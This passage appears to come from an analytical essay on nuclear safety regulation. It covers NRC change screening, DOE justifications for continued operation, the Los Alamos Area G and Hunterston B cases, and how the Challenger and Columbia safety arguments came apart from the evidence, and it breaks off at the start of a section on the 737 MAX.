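| Change | Permitted increase (rem) | Calculated dose (rem) | Margin left (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60.0 | 240.0 |
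| 1 | 24.0 | 84.0 | 216.0 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 105.6 | 194.4 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 125.0 | 175.0 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 142.5 | 157.5 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 158.3 | 141.7 |
| 6 | 14.2 | 172.5 | 127.5 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 185.2 | 114.8 |

Each change uses up a tenth of the remaining margin, so seven changes reduce it from 240 rem to 240 × 0.9⁷, or about 115 rem. The dose has tripled, though none of the changes needed approval. If the operator had proposed the whole 125 rem increase as one change, it would have been more than five times the allowance.

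For many accidents, a second cap stops the increases much sooner. NRC's Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff use to assess licence applications, sets lower guideline values for accidents that are more likely than the worst case. The value for dropping spent fuel is 75 rem, so a plant that started at 60 rem could add only 15 rem. After that, it would need approval for any increase above about 0.1 rem, the amount NRC regards as calculation error. The full run in the table is possible only where no lower guideline applies. NRC mentions one such case, a steam generator tube that ruptures while the cooling water already contains a burst of radioactive iodine.

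Even without the lower cap, the total can never reach the limit, and NRC receives a summary of every change. The tenth-of-margin test is therefore fairly good at preventing a breach of the limit, but weaker at keeping the plant close to what NRC reviewed. An operator can make up for this by recording in each evaluation both the increase over the current dose and the increase over the last dose that NRC examined.

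The moving baseline can also penalise improvements, as some commenters complained in 1998. A plant with a dose of 60 rem is allowed to raise it to 84 rem in one step. If an improvement first reduces the dose to 40 rem, the plant's next change is allowed to raise it only to 66 rem.

### How screening goes wrong

An operator can avoid review, deliberately or not, by splitting a change into smaller ones. The table shows this for dose, and the switch to a less cautious method shows it for calculations. Modifications from the same project may also each look small when they arrive as separate work orders.

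Combining changes can also hide a problem. NRC worried that in a joint evaluation, a beneficial change could offset a harmful one and make the package appear to need no approval. Commenters proposed evaluating changes together when one makes the others necessary, when they address a single design problem, or when they belong to one project. NRC agreed with much of this and left the details to guidance. The "one project" condition seems the weakest, because the operator decides where a project begins and ends. The operator should evaluate a harmful change alone unless it needs the beneficial change to work, in which case it makes sense to assess them together.

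Screening a proposal out too early is harder to notice, because the operator never answers the eight questions. Whether to screen a change out depends on how broadly the operator defines a design function, and in 2000 NRC asked for public comment on the industry's definition before settling its guidance. Digital replacements for older controls are difficult to screen because they may do the same job as the old equipment, but identical software in several backup systems can make them all fail together. NRC inspectors found inconsistencies in some operators' engineering evaluations of digital changes and problems in how they had documented their answers to the eight questions. In 2021 the agency clarified some of the industry's screening examples involving increased response times.

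An evaluator can also mistakenly compare a proposed change with the existing equipment instead of the accepted analysis. Suppose the analysis assumes that a valve closes within 10 seconds, and the installed valve takes 8. A replacement that takes 9 seconds is slower, but the analysis still covers it, and the NRC would not count this as an increase in consequences. Now suppose the plant fitted an 11-second valve years ago without an evaluation. Another 11-second valve would seem to be a like-for-like replacement, although both are outside the analysis. The engineer needs to look up the assumed closing time, because the last work order only shows what was installed before.

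If operators responded to these failures by evaluating everything, engineers would have to evaluate hundreds of trivial changes. They would have less time for the few that matter, and might start filling in the form by habit. In its comments on the 1999 revision, the industry argued against evaluating everything. NRC's draft had treated every addition to the plant as a change, and most of those who commented on the definition wanted a way to screen out proposals that could not affect how the design works. Otherwise, they said, even trivial additions would need a full evaluation. NRC agreed and narrowed the definition.

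Fully evaluating every proposed change would waste effort, as the industry argued, but a five-minute screening question saves time only if the person answering it knows what the analysis relies on. An operator can check this with little effort by having someone else re-examine a sample of the proposals it screened out. If the second person often disagrees, the operator is screening out too much.

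### What other regulators leave to the operator

DOE still uses the term "unreviewed safety question" for its nuclear facilities, with wording close to the old reactor rule. A contractor needs DOE's approval if a change could even slightly increase the probability or consequences of an analysed accident or equipment failure, or could create a new type of either. The contractor decides whether a change meets these criteria, using a procedure DOE has approved, and sends DOE a summary each year.

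Britain lets nuclear operators design more of the process themselves. Condition 22 of the standard nuclear site licence requires the operator to write its own arrangements for controlling modifications and experiments, and has no list like the eight US criteria. The arrangements must classify modifications and experiments by safety significance and require documents that justify each one. ONR can insist on approving parts of these arrangements. Where the arrangements divide a modification into stages, ONR can also require its consent before the operator starts the next stage.

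British operators commonly grade a modification by the harm it could do if someone designed it or carried it out badly. This guards against a weakness in the US approach, where the evaluator mainly judges the expected effects of the change. An engineer who has misunderstood a modification will probably misjudge its effects as well, and may conclude that nobody else needs to look at it. Under the British grading, a modification to a vital system gets close scrutiny even when the engineer is confident that it will make no difference. The drawback is that some harmless work goes through a demanding review.

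Offshore operators in British waters revise their own safety cases, but a revision that makes a "material change" cannot take effect until the regulator accepts it. Under HSE's guidance, a change is material if it alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. The operator has to judge whether a change does this, and has no threshold as precise as a tenth of the remaining margin. It must also review the whole case at least every five years, which is a chance to notice small changes that have added up. A series like the seven dose increases could well be material in total even if no single step was, but someone has to compare the result with the accepted case to find out.

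### The US proposals of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, directing NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. NRC published a large package of reactor proposals on 16 July 2026, according to its announcement of public webinars. The package includes two proposed amendments to section 50.59, set out in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

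One proposal would let operators use numerical risk estimates for criteria 1 and 2, which cover accident frequency and equipment failure. Most US plants have a computer model that estimates the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core and of a large, early release of radioactive material. If a change raised these figures only slightly, the operator could use that to show that any increase in accident frequency or equipment failure was minimal. NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application, and the model would have to cover the change fully. The operator would also have to preserve safety margins and independent layers of protection. The other six criteria would remain, and operators could keep using engineering judgement if they preferred.

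NRC had rejected this idea in 1999, explaining that section 50.59 concerns the accidents a plant is designed to withstand, while the risk figures also include more severe ones. That difference still matters because a change could make a particular accident noticeably more frequent but barely affect the chance of core damage, if the plant copes well with that accident. NRC now argues that a very small increase in calculated risk can reasonably count as leaving the original safety basis intact. This is sensible if the purpose is to limit danger to the public, but an operator using the new route could move further from the frequencies in its submitted analysis without asking for approval.

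The other amendment would relax criterion 8. An operator could change its calculation methods without getting each one approved if NRC had approved its programme for testing whether models are credible. That approval would have to cover the particular method, and the new method would have to pass the programme's tests. NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from adopting better tools, since a more accurate model can require a licence amendment. This is a fair point, because computing has improved greatly since many of these reports were written. But a more realistic model often shows extra margin below a limit, and the 1999 rule was meant to let NRC examine that margin before an operator used it. Under the proposal, NRC would rely on the operator's testing programme for that check.

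Operators of newer designs can use an industry method instead of the eight criteria. NRC has accepted this method for plants that base their licences more heavily on risk estimates. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) gives the guide's date as 11 June 2026.

The amendments to section 50.59 were still proposals in the autumn. In July, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said he wanted the commission to review the final package around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency has finalised a different rule, which lets licence applicants reuse data from government reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the agency called this rule the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order.

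Another part of the package would affect change screening without altering section 50.59. NRC proposes to raise the accident dose allowed for control room staff from 5 to 10 rem, with higher values for some plants. In one of the agency's 1999 examples, a ventilation change raises the dose to staff from 4 to 4.5 rem. The operator needs approval because this 0.5 rem increase is more than a tenth of the remaining 1 rem margin. With a limit of 10 rem, the remaining margin would be 6 rem, and a tenth of that is 0.6 rem. If NRC kept the tenth-of-margin test, the operator could then make the same change without approval.

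## Deciding whether to keep operating after an incident or a discovered error

Operators screen changes before making them, but after an incident, or when someone finds an error in an old calculation, the operator has to choose what state to keep the plant in while it works out whether the submitted analysis still holds. Regulators describe the steps differently, but the order is much the same. The operator makes the plant safe, tells the regulator, decides whether the analysis is inadequate and evaluates the consequences. It then stops, restricts the operation or continues under a *justification for continued operation*, which is a time-limited case for operating while the problem is unresolved.

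### From discovery to decision

DOE gives its contractors a detailed timetable. Suppose an engineer at a waste store suspects that its fire calculation assumed wider gaps between rows of drums than the building really has. Under DOE's guide, the contractor would take these steps:

1. Check whether the information is credible enough to put the analysis in doubt, within seven days at most. If it clearly is, declare the problem at once.
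2. Make the store safe, for example by keeping vehicles out or posting a fire watch. The contractor chooses the restrictions, and DOE can order more.
3. Notify DOE in writing and list the restrictions.
4. Within seven days of declaring the problem, answer the change-screening questions as if someone had proposed the narrower gaps as a modification, and tell DOE the result.
5. Evaluate the safety of the situation, and send DOE the evaluation before lifting any restriction. If the modification would have needed DOE's approval, the evaluation is normally due within 30 days, and DOE has to approve it.
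6. Widen the gaps or revise the analysis. If neither is possible within about a month, keep the work stopped or ask DOE to approve a justification for continued operation.

The contractor can correct the description and keep operating if the answers in step 4 show that it could have approved the narrower gaps itself.

The restrictions come before the detailed analysis because the analysis can take months. DOE tells contractors not to delay declaring a problem while they calculate how serious the error is or design safeguards for it. When an outside review raises many concerns at once, DOE suggests that shutting down may be reasonable. If the contractor does not shut down, it should agree with DOE on the order in which to address the concerns, unless one is an imminent hazard.

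Stopping is not always the safest choice. Shutting down a reactor changes its power and temperature quickly, and losing the electricity it supplies during severe weather can further weaken an already weak grid. A waste store that stops all work may leave hazardous drums untreated. DOE therefore accepts that a "safe condition" can include continued operation if an evaluation shows that the affected equipment can still perform its function.

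### Operability determinations at US reactors

At a US power reactor, one person on shift often has to make the decision. The technical specifications list the equipment that must be operable in each state of the plant. When a fault casts doubt on that equipment, a senior reactor operator, who holds an NRC licence, decides whether there is reasonable assurance that it can perform its safety function. This decision is called an *operability determination*. Engineers may write the supporting evaluation, but the senior operator on shift must approve it. NRC does not approve the determination, although its inspectors can challenge it.

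The NRC classes equipment as either operable or inoperable. Equipment counts as operable until someone finds a condition with a real effect on its function. After that, the operator needs positive evidence to keep calling it operable, such as a test, a calculation or experience with the same fault elsewhere.

The NRC illustrates this with an emergency diesel generator whose bearing runs hot during a test. The senior operator may decide that the generator is still operable. An inspector may then notice that the temperature has been rising over several tests, or that the manufacturer's limit is lower than the temperature that triggers the alarm. Either fact could change that decision. The operator also can't ignore the cause of a failed test and repeat the test until the equipment passes.

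The manual used to distinguish an "immediate" determination from a later "prompt" one, but NRC's *Change Notice 19-032* (2019) removed both terms. The operator now has to assess the condition without undue delay, collect any missing information that could change the decision, and declare the equipment inoperable if later evidence contradicts that decision.

If the equipment is inoperable, the operator must shut down or follow the remedial actions in the technical specifications, as NRC's *Operability Guidance* explains. These typically let a plant run for a set time with one of two backup systems out of service. An operator who cannot comply in time can seek a licence amendment, as Millstone's operator did when the sea became too warm. If there is no time for an amendment, the operator can ask NRC not to enforce the requirement for a short period, which is called enforcement discretion. NRC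 reserves this for unexpected situations, such as when compliance would force a shutdown that does not improve safety.

Operability determinations are also more flexible than the change rule. An engineer can use a newer calculation method to judge whether a damaged component still works, even if NRC has not approved that method for the plant. The method has to suit the equipment and the fault, and the engineer should compare a "best estimate" method with the original one to check that it does not overstate performance. This flexibility makes sense when a quick, realistic calculation can prevent an unnecessary shutdown, but the temporary answer can easily become permanent. The change rule applies if the operator uses the method in its final solution, or if it never corrects an accidental departure from the safety analysis report, since leaving the departure in place amounts to a change.

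### Who approves continued operation, and for how long

A contractor uses a DOE justification for continued operation when it has already found that a facility is outside its submitted analysis and wants permission to keep operating that way temporarily. The contractor has to describe which operations would continue and why they need to, what extra controls would apply, how it will correct the problem, and what event will end the arrangement. The supporting analysis can be simpler than the original if it is also more cautious.

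DOE's guide says that a justification should not last longer than 12 months, and that contractors should not use one for planned work or to get around DOE's refusal of a change to the analysis. In *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal agency that advises DOE on safety at its nuclear weapons sites, asked for the regulation itself to require DOE's approval of each justification. It also asked DOE to consider the cumulative effect of changes when reviewing updated analyses. Two years later, DOE's guide still described its advice on justifications as recommendations rather than requirements.

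Offshore operators in British waters use an *operational risk assessment* when a safety-critical item, such as a gas detector or a firewater pump, no longer meets its required performance. The assessment identifies the accidents the item helps to prevent or limit, and sets temporary measures and a deadline for the repair. The company's own managers and technical specialists approve it. HSE does not approve each assessment, but its inspectors can examine them and order dangerous work to stop. A weakness that becomes permanent may be a material change, which requires HSE's acceptance.

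| | Question | Who approves | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operability determination (US reactors) | Can this equipment still perform its safety function? | The senior reactor operator on shift | When the operator corrects the fault, or new evidence contradicts the decision |
| Justification for continued operation (DOE) | Can the facility operate temporarily outside its analysis? | DOE | At an event or date set in advance, within 12 months |
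| Operational risk assessment (UK offshore) | Can the installation continue with a weakened safeguard? | The company's managers and specialists | At the date the company sets, unless it approves an extension |

A shift supervisor can decide within the hour, while a government office may take months, as one did at Los Alamos. The people who decide quickly are also under the most direct pressure to keep the plant running. Regulators can compensate for that pressure by checking a sample of decisions afterwards. NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), an inspection procedure in force since July, requires at least 13 such checks a year at most sites with one reactor and 17 at most sites with two.

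### What a sound justification has to show

Whichever procedure applies, the operating justification needs new analysis done after the incident. Repeating the original safety case does not help if the incident has put one of its premises in doubt. The table lists the five things a reviewer should be able to find.

| A sound justification contains | A weak substitute |
|---|---|
| The premise that the incident put in doubt | A description of the incident and the repair |
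| Fresh evidence about that premise | The original calculation, or years without an accident |
| Compensatory measures that someone has shown to work | A list of new instructions |
| An end date tied to a specific correction | A promise to review the matter |
| The combined effect of other open justifications | A separate assessment of each problem |

An operator can usually describe what broke, but also has to work out which statement in the analysis the failure contradicts. If a fuel leak catches fire, the analysis may be wrong about how often leaks occur, how quickly staff detect them or how far a fire can spread. Replacing the leaking pipe does not resolve doubts about detection or fire spread. For this reason, the NRC asks its inspectors to check that the operator is looking beyond the most obvious symptoms.

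**The evidence** has to be information that could have shown the premise to be false, such as an inspection of similar parts or a test under accident conditions. A record of surviving the same fault is much weaker evidence. NASA's shuttle *Columbia* and Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, both flew again after warnings and then had fatal accidents.

A *compensatory measure* is a temporary safeguard that makes up for a credited control that is missing or weakened. NRC inspectors check that each measure is in place and works as intended. If, for example, a valve no longer opens automatically and a staff member has to open it by hand, the operator needs to show that this person would notice the problem, reach the valve and open it within the time the analysis allows, ideally by timing a rehearsal. The measure also changes the plant or its procedures, so it needs its own change screening.

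DOE prefers to tie the end date to an event, such as when a modified system is in routine use and staff have been trained on it. The event can be delayed indefinitely, so setting a calendar date as well makes someone decide again whether to keep operating.

Two justifications for continued operation may each be sound alone but conflict when combined, for example if they rely on the same person to open valves at opposite ends of the building at the same time. In its guide, DOE asks contractors to consider the cumulative effect of other faults when they evaluate damaged equipment, but it omits this from the suggested contents for a justification. A contractor following that outline could therefore miss the conflict unless someone keeps count of open justifications and reads them together.

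### How extensions add up

A short period with a weakened safeguard can carry as much risk as a long period of normal operation. Suppose a safety barrier is needed once in 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year, and normally fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of accidents in a normal year is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000 years.

Now suppose an inspection shows that the barrier has deteriorated and would fail on 1 demand in 10. The operator asks to keep operating for 30 days while it obtains a spare part. The expected number of accidents over those 30 days is 0.05 × 0.1 × 30/365, or about 0.00041, which is about 80% of the number expected in a normal year. If the part arrives late and the operator receives three 30-day extensions, the total grows as follows.

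| Days with the weakened barrier | Expected accidents | Equivalent years of normal operation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0.00041 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 0.00082 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 0.00123 | 2.5 |
| 120 | 0.00164 | 3.3 |

Each request is for the same 30 days and the same small increase in risk, so someone who accepted the first has little reason to refuse the next. By the end, the operator has taken on more than three years' worth of normal risk in four months. An extension request should therefore state the total risk since the discovery as well as the increase the extension would add. It also needs to explain why the previous end date was missed, because a supplier that has missed three delivery dates may miss a fourth.

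In the same model, assessing problems separately can understate their combined risk. Suppose another open problem doubles demands to 0.1 a year. With a healthy barrier, this would add 0.0005 accidents a year. The weakened barrier alone adds 0.0045. These increases sum to 0.005, but with both problems present the rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year, an increase of 0.0095. The combined increase is almost twice the sum because more demands now reach a weaker barrier.

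An incident may also cast doubt on the assumed demand rate. If the rate is 0.05 a year, the chance of two or more demands in three years is only about 1%. An operator that has just had its second demand in three years should explain why it still believes that figure before using it in the calculation.

This arithmetic helps an operator decide how long a known weakness can be tolerated. It cannot show that a damaged component is operable, because the NRC requires whoever makes that judgement to assume the accident has occurred.

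### The 2007 review of DOE's justifications

DNFSB (2007) examined how contractors used these temporary cases at DOE's weapons sites and found nearly 50 in effect on 10 January 2007. Their average age was 434 days, about 73% were more than a year old, and the oldest had lasted over four years. The true number may have been higher, because many sites had no reliable way of tracking them. In the barrier example, operating for 434 days would add up to nearly 12 years' worth of normal risk, though the actual risk at these facilities depended on what was wrong and what extra controls they had.

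Many of the justifications did not concern an unexpected discovery. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which processes nuclear materials, 13 of the 18 appeared to cover planned operations or maintenance. A contractor at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had used one so it could complete overdue safety checks. DOE's guidance at the time ruled out justifications for planned work, but some sites had written their own instructions that allowed them. The manual at Pantex, the weapons assembly plant in Texas, covered the subject in two sentences.

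A contractor planning new work can wait for a proper revision of the analysis, but a temporary justification lets the work start sooner with less scrutiny. DNFSB found that none of the site procedures it reviewed required the rigour expected of an important change to the analysis.

For comparison, DNFSB looked at NRC's use of enforcement discretion. NRC regulated 104 reactors, and most of the cases it approved in 2006 lasted only one or two days. The comparison makes the reactor industry look slightly better than it should, because enforcement discretion covers departures from licence conditions and technical specifications, while a reactor operator can keep running with other faults for much longer after judging the equipment operable. Even so, a DOE contractor that needed four years could not reasonably call its justification a short-term response.

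DNFSB asked DOE to assess the safety significance of the open justifications, resolve the underlying problems and write better guidance. DOE headquarters had already begun asking sites for information when the letter went out in April 2007. The July 2022 guide is much more detailed than the roughly four paragraphs that DNFSB criticised, and it includes the 12-month limit.

### Los Alamos Area G

Area G at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico stores and repackages radioactive waste, including waste contaminated with plutonium. The contractor N3B took over in April 2018 and inherited a safety analysis that its predecessor had last updated in 2017. In January 2020 N3B reported that the analysis made a doubtful assumption about the spacing between rows of containers. That spacing affected how many containers would burn if a vehicle spilled fuel and the pool caught fire. DOE then questioned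 the assumed depth of the fuel pool, and N3B declared that assumption inadequate too.

DOE told N3B to look for similar errors. N3B's review of fire accidents led it to declare seven more potential inadequacies, and a review of spills and impacts led to another four. In total, N3B declared 24 between January 2020 and March 2022, according to DNFSB's *LANL Area G Safety Posture and Justifications for Continued Operation* (2022). Much of the increase came from the closer searching DOE wanted, so the number alone does not show that the site became less safe during that period.

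The delays are harder to defend. In February 2020 N3B declared a problem with how it sampled flammable gas in waste drums, and in March it sent DOE an evaluation. DOE's local office took 167 days to reject it. N3B sent a revised version in October, and the office took another 125 days to approve it, a year after the declaration. The office blamed a staff shortage. DOE headquarters said it had not known about the delays and promised reviews within two weeks in future.

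Two of the 24 declarations recorded the expiry of earlier temporary cases, both on 29 December 2020. N3B had to return to the problems when the cases expired, but it then covered them with another justification, dated September 2021. An end date achieves little if the operator usually responds by writing a new temporary case.

DOE approved six justifications in all, with 49 new safety controls. Most of the controls were administrative, meaning they relied on people following rules, such as keeping fuel below a set quantity or watching for fires. For three accidents, the calculated dose to someone outside the site was still about 10 to 18 rem with the controls in place, compared with DOE's guideline of 25 rem.

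The highest figure, 18.1 rem, was for a fire involving four sealed radioactive sources used to calibrate a measuring instrument. N3B calculated it with a method for estimating airborne powder that DOE's current handbook did not recommend, although a newer DOE standard included it. With the handbook's more cautious value, the dose would have approached or exceeded 25 rem. N3B expected to need all four sources for only about five hours a year, so a fire was unlikely to coincide with their use. N3B also said it could lower the dose from another accident, a dropped load of waste, from 9.85 to 6.7 rem by reducing the permitted radioactive content.

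DNFSB's staff considered the arrangements adequate for the limited work planned until a new analysis was expected to take effect in 2023. N3B did not submit that analysis until July 2024, and DOE approved it that November with nine conditions. One of DOE's aims was to stop operating under several justifications at once. But DNFSB (2025) found that the new analysis still relied heavily on administrative controls and left out some urgent work, including venting tritium containers that might hold flammable gas. DOE asked for a more usable revision by March 2026. N3B submitted one that month, and DNFSB (2026) reported in June that N3B had resubmitted it for approval.

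The justifications at Area G identified the doubtful assumptions and added controls, but their weakness was an end date that depended on a replacement analysis, which was repeatedly delayed. DNFSB's staff had judged the controls adequate for a short interval, so someone needed to repeat that judgement each time the interval grew.

### Hunterston B

EDF Energy handled a breached limit differently at Hunterston B, a two-reactor nuclear power station in Scotland. Each reactor core contained about 3,000 graphite bricks, which formed the channels for the fuel and the control rods. Radiation makes the bricks shrink and crack over time. If enough of them moved out of line, especially in an earthquake, the control rods might not enter the core to shut the reactor down.

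In its safety case for Reactor 3, EDF showed that the core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks and set an operating limit of 350 to leave a margin. The dates and counts below come mainly from ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020).

| Date | Reactor 3 |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Inspectors first find this type of crack in the main group of bricks |
| March 2018 | An inspection during a shutdown finds more than 350 cracked bricks |
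| June 2019 | EDF submits a revised safety case |
| August 2020 | ONR allows about six months of operation, with a predicted 781 cracked bricks at the end and a new tolerance level of 1,331 |
| April 2021 | ONR allows a final period of about six months before the station removes its fuel |

Reactor 3 therefore stayed shut for about 29 months, even though the inspection had found it well within the 700 bricks that EDF had shown to be tolerable. NucNet's *Plant Operation* reported that the company spent more than £125 million on investigating the core. The reactor was already off for inspection, and EDF needed ONR's consent to restart it (ONR, 2020). This is partly why delay kept the reactor shut, whereas at Area G it prolonged operation under temporary controls.

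The revised case also addressed the failed premise. EDF's earlier predictions had left out the possibility that one cracked brick could crack its neighbours. The new model included this, and ONR asked EDF to update it with results from a January 2020 inspection of Reactor 4. ONR's independent advisers made their own predictions and obtained similar results.

While revising the case, EDF found that it had also underestimated how an earthquake would shake the core, and that some of the keys joining the bricks could be up to 45% weaker than it had assumed. ONR's graphite inspector then asked whether more cracks might form during an earthquake. EDF estimated up to 100 additional badly cracked bricks, on top of the 49 it expected after six months. The total of about 150 was half the 300 allowed for in its analysis.

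ONR accepted EDF's new case without a separate operating limit because EDF had still shown how much cracking the core could tolerate, and the condition it predicted after six months was well short of that level. The predicted 781 cracks did exceed both the old operating limit and the old tolerance level, so EDF could be accused of escaping its limit by raising it. But the raw count overstates the problem, because bricks with a single narrow crack behave almost like intact ones. Predictions for the wider and multiple cracks that can distort the core were far below the tolerance level. Any further operation would need another inspection and another safety case.

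In ONR's *An operational safety case for Hunterston B R3 to a core burn-up* (2020), the graphite inspector noted that the new case did not demonstrate any margin beyond 1,331 cracks. The inspector rated EDF's submission amber because it had needed significant extra evidence, and warned that the method was nearing the limit of its usefulness. EDF therefore could not expect to keep raising the number of cracks it could justify by refining the same calculations.

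ONR let Reactor 4 return to service before Reactor 3, in August 2019, for about four months. Its core was less cracked than Reactor 3's, and four months of operation would bring it roughly to the condition that inspectors had already seen in Reactor 3. Reactor 3 had no such precedent, because no other reactor of its type in Britain had reached the level of cracking that EDF proposed for it.

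## How reasons for operating came apart from the analysis

When inspectors found too many cracked bricks at Hunterston B, EDF kept the reactor shut until it had a new analysis. By contrast, NASA had evidence against a premise of its safety argument for two space shuttles but let flights continue for other reasons, as did Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with the 737 MAX airliner. *Challenger*, *Columbia* and two 737 MAXs then crashed or broke up, killing everyone aboard. Investigators later obtained memos, briefing slides and emails that show fairly precisely when the reasons for flying stopped matching the analysis.

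### Challenger and the booster seals

The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, each a stack of steel segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected that hot gas would never touch the rings and that the pressure at ignition would push the joint closed. It also expected the second ring to seal if the first failed. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how evidence against these expectations had built up over nine years.

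| Date | What engineers learned | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opens instead of closing | Thiokol sees no significant problem, though a NASA engineer calls leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | Hot gas erodes a ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | Nobody raises it at the readiness review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | NASA's booster managers accept that the second ring may not seal once the joint opens | NASA reclassifies the joint as having no backup, then waives the rule that requires one |
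| February 1984 | Gas erodes two more rings | NASA accepts some erosion on future flights |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53 °F, gas gets past the first ring and heats the second | Thiokol calls the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint has lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | NASA imposes a launch constraint, then waives it six times |

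By 1984 the argument had changed from gas not reaching the rings to gas not eroding them too much. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. The calculation also assumed that the first ring had sealed, but the nozzle ring found in June 1985 had not. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the Commission that later tests had raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches, but the nozzle ring had lost even more than that.

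Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the joints between segments was suspect too. He replied that a weak leak test had failed to reveal a bad ring in the nozzle, and that the other joints already had a stronger test. The launch constraint therefore covered only the nozzle joint and not the joints between segments, one of which failed on *Challenger*.

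Under Marshall's rules, a launch constraint stood until engineers had solved the problem or could show that it would not happen on the next flight. Mulloy took the constraint to mean that each readiness review had to compare the latest damage with earlier damage. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although it had not fixed the joint. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said he did it "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's staff then recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. The constraint did not come up as an open problem in the review for *Challenger*.

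Nobody completed an analysis of how temperature affected the O-rings. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between two plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint does at ignition. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, with very cold weather forecast, managers looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings. They saw damage at temperatures from 53 °F to 75 °F and no clear pattern, because they had left out the flights without damage.

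The Commission included those flights in its analysis. Rings were damaged on all four flights at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 °F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. NASA had also begun using a stronger leak test in 1984, which contributed to damage. For the 15 flights after that change, six of which had damage, the chance is still about 1 in 90. These odds are rough because the dividing temperature was chosen from the same data, but they would have justified a delay.

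The booster joints were at about 31 °F when *Challenger* launched on 28 January 1986. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

### Columbia and the foam

A layer of foam kept ice from forming on the shuttle's external tank, which held very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen. NASA's design requirements barred the tank from shedding debris from its critical zone, apart from material that heating normally wears away. The specification for the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles covered impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. Yet on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris caused damage on every later flight.

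On 7 October 2002, during shuttle flight STS-112, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the "bipod ramp", a block of foam shaped by hand over one of the fittings that attached the orbiter to the tank. The piece hit a booster and left a gouge about three inches deep. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classing the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have obliged part of the agency to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA had classed every earlier bipod loss it knew about that way. This time, shuttle managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, which did not hold up a launch.

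On 31 October Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the reasons for launching the next flight, STS-113.

| Reason on the slides | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|
| The ramp's design had not changed since a flight in 1993, and nothing about its manufacture had changed over the last 60 tanks | The design had changed |
| Foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights | Only three of those flights had a known ramp loss |
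| The workers who applied the foam each had over 20 years' experience | Experienced workers had also applied the foam that came off |
| The chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before | It had just come off, and nobody had reduced the chance |

NASA's headquarters safety office added an estimate that foam had a 99% chance of staying on. The office counted only 61 flights, which left out three earlier losses, and included the right-hand ramp, which had never shed foam. After the accident, the Board reviewed all the usable images and found that the left-hand ramp had lost foam on 7 of 72 flights, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss over the next two flights was about 19%, rather than the 2% implied by the office's estimate.

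People at the meeting agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk". NASA's definition of this term required the circumstances behind the threat to be fully known and unlikely to recur. Engineers didn't know why the foam came off, and it kept recurring. Nobody updated the hazard report on debris. NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis when someone changed the design, but not when an anomaly contradicted the analysis.

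*Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003 as STS-107, and foam from the same ramp hit its left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. Five days later Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission and had attended the October review, emailed her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". The Board found that she was mostly concerned about the effect on the next launch, which would need its own rationale.

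Engineers estimated the damage to the tiles with a formula called Crater. NASA had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the engineers put this piece of foam at about 1,200. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this partly because the formula had overstated damage in tests with small debris, though nobody knew whether it would do so for a piece 400 times larger. For the wing's front edge, they extrapolated from tests with ice and judged that the foam would not go through. They also wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them. The foam had broken the front edge, and *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

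### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS could act on a false reading from a single sensor. If that happened, the safety argument relied on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it in time. They were unlikely to know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's agreement.

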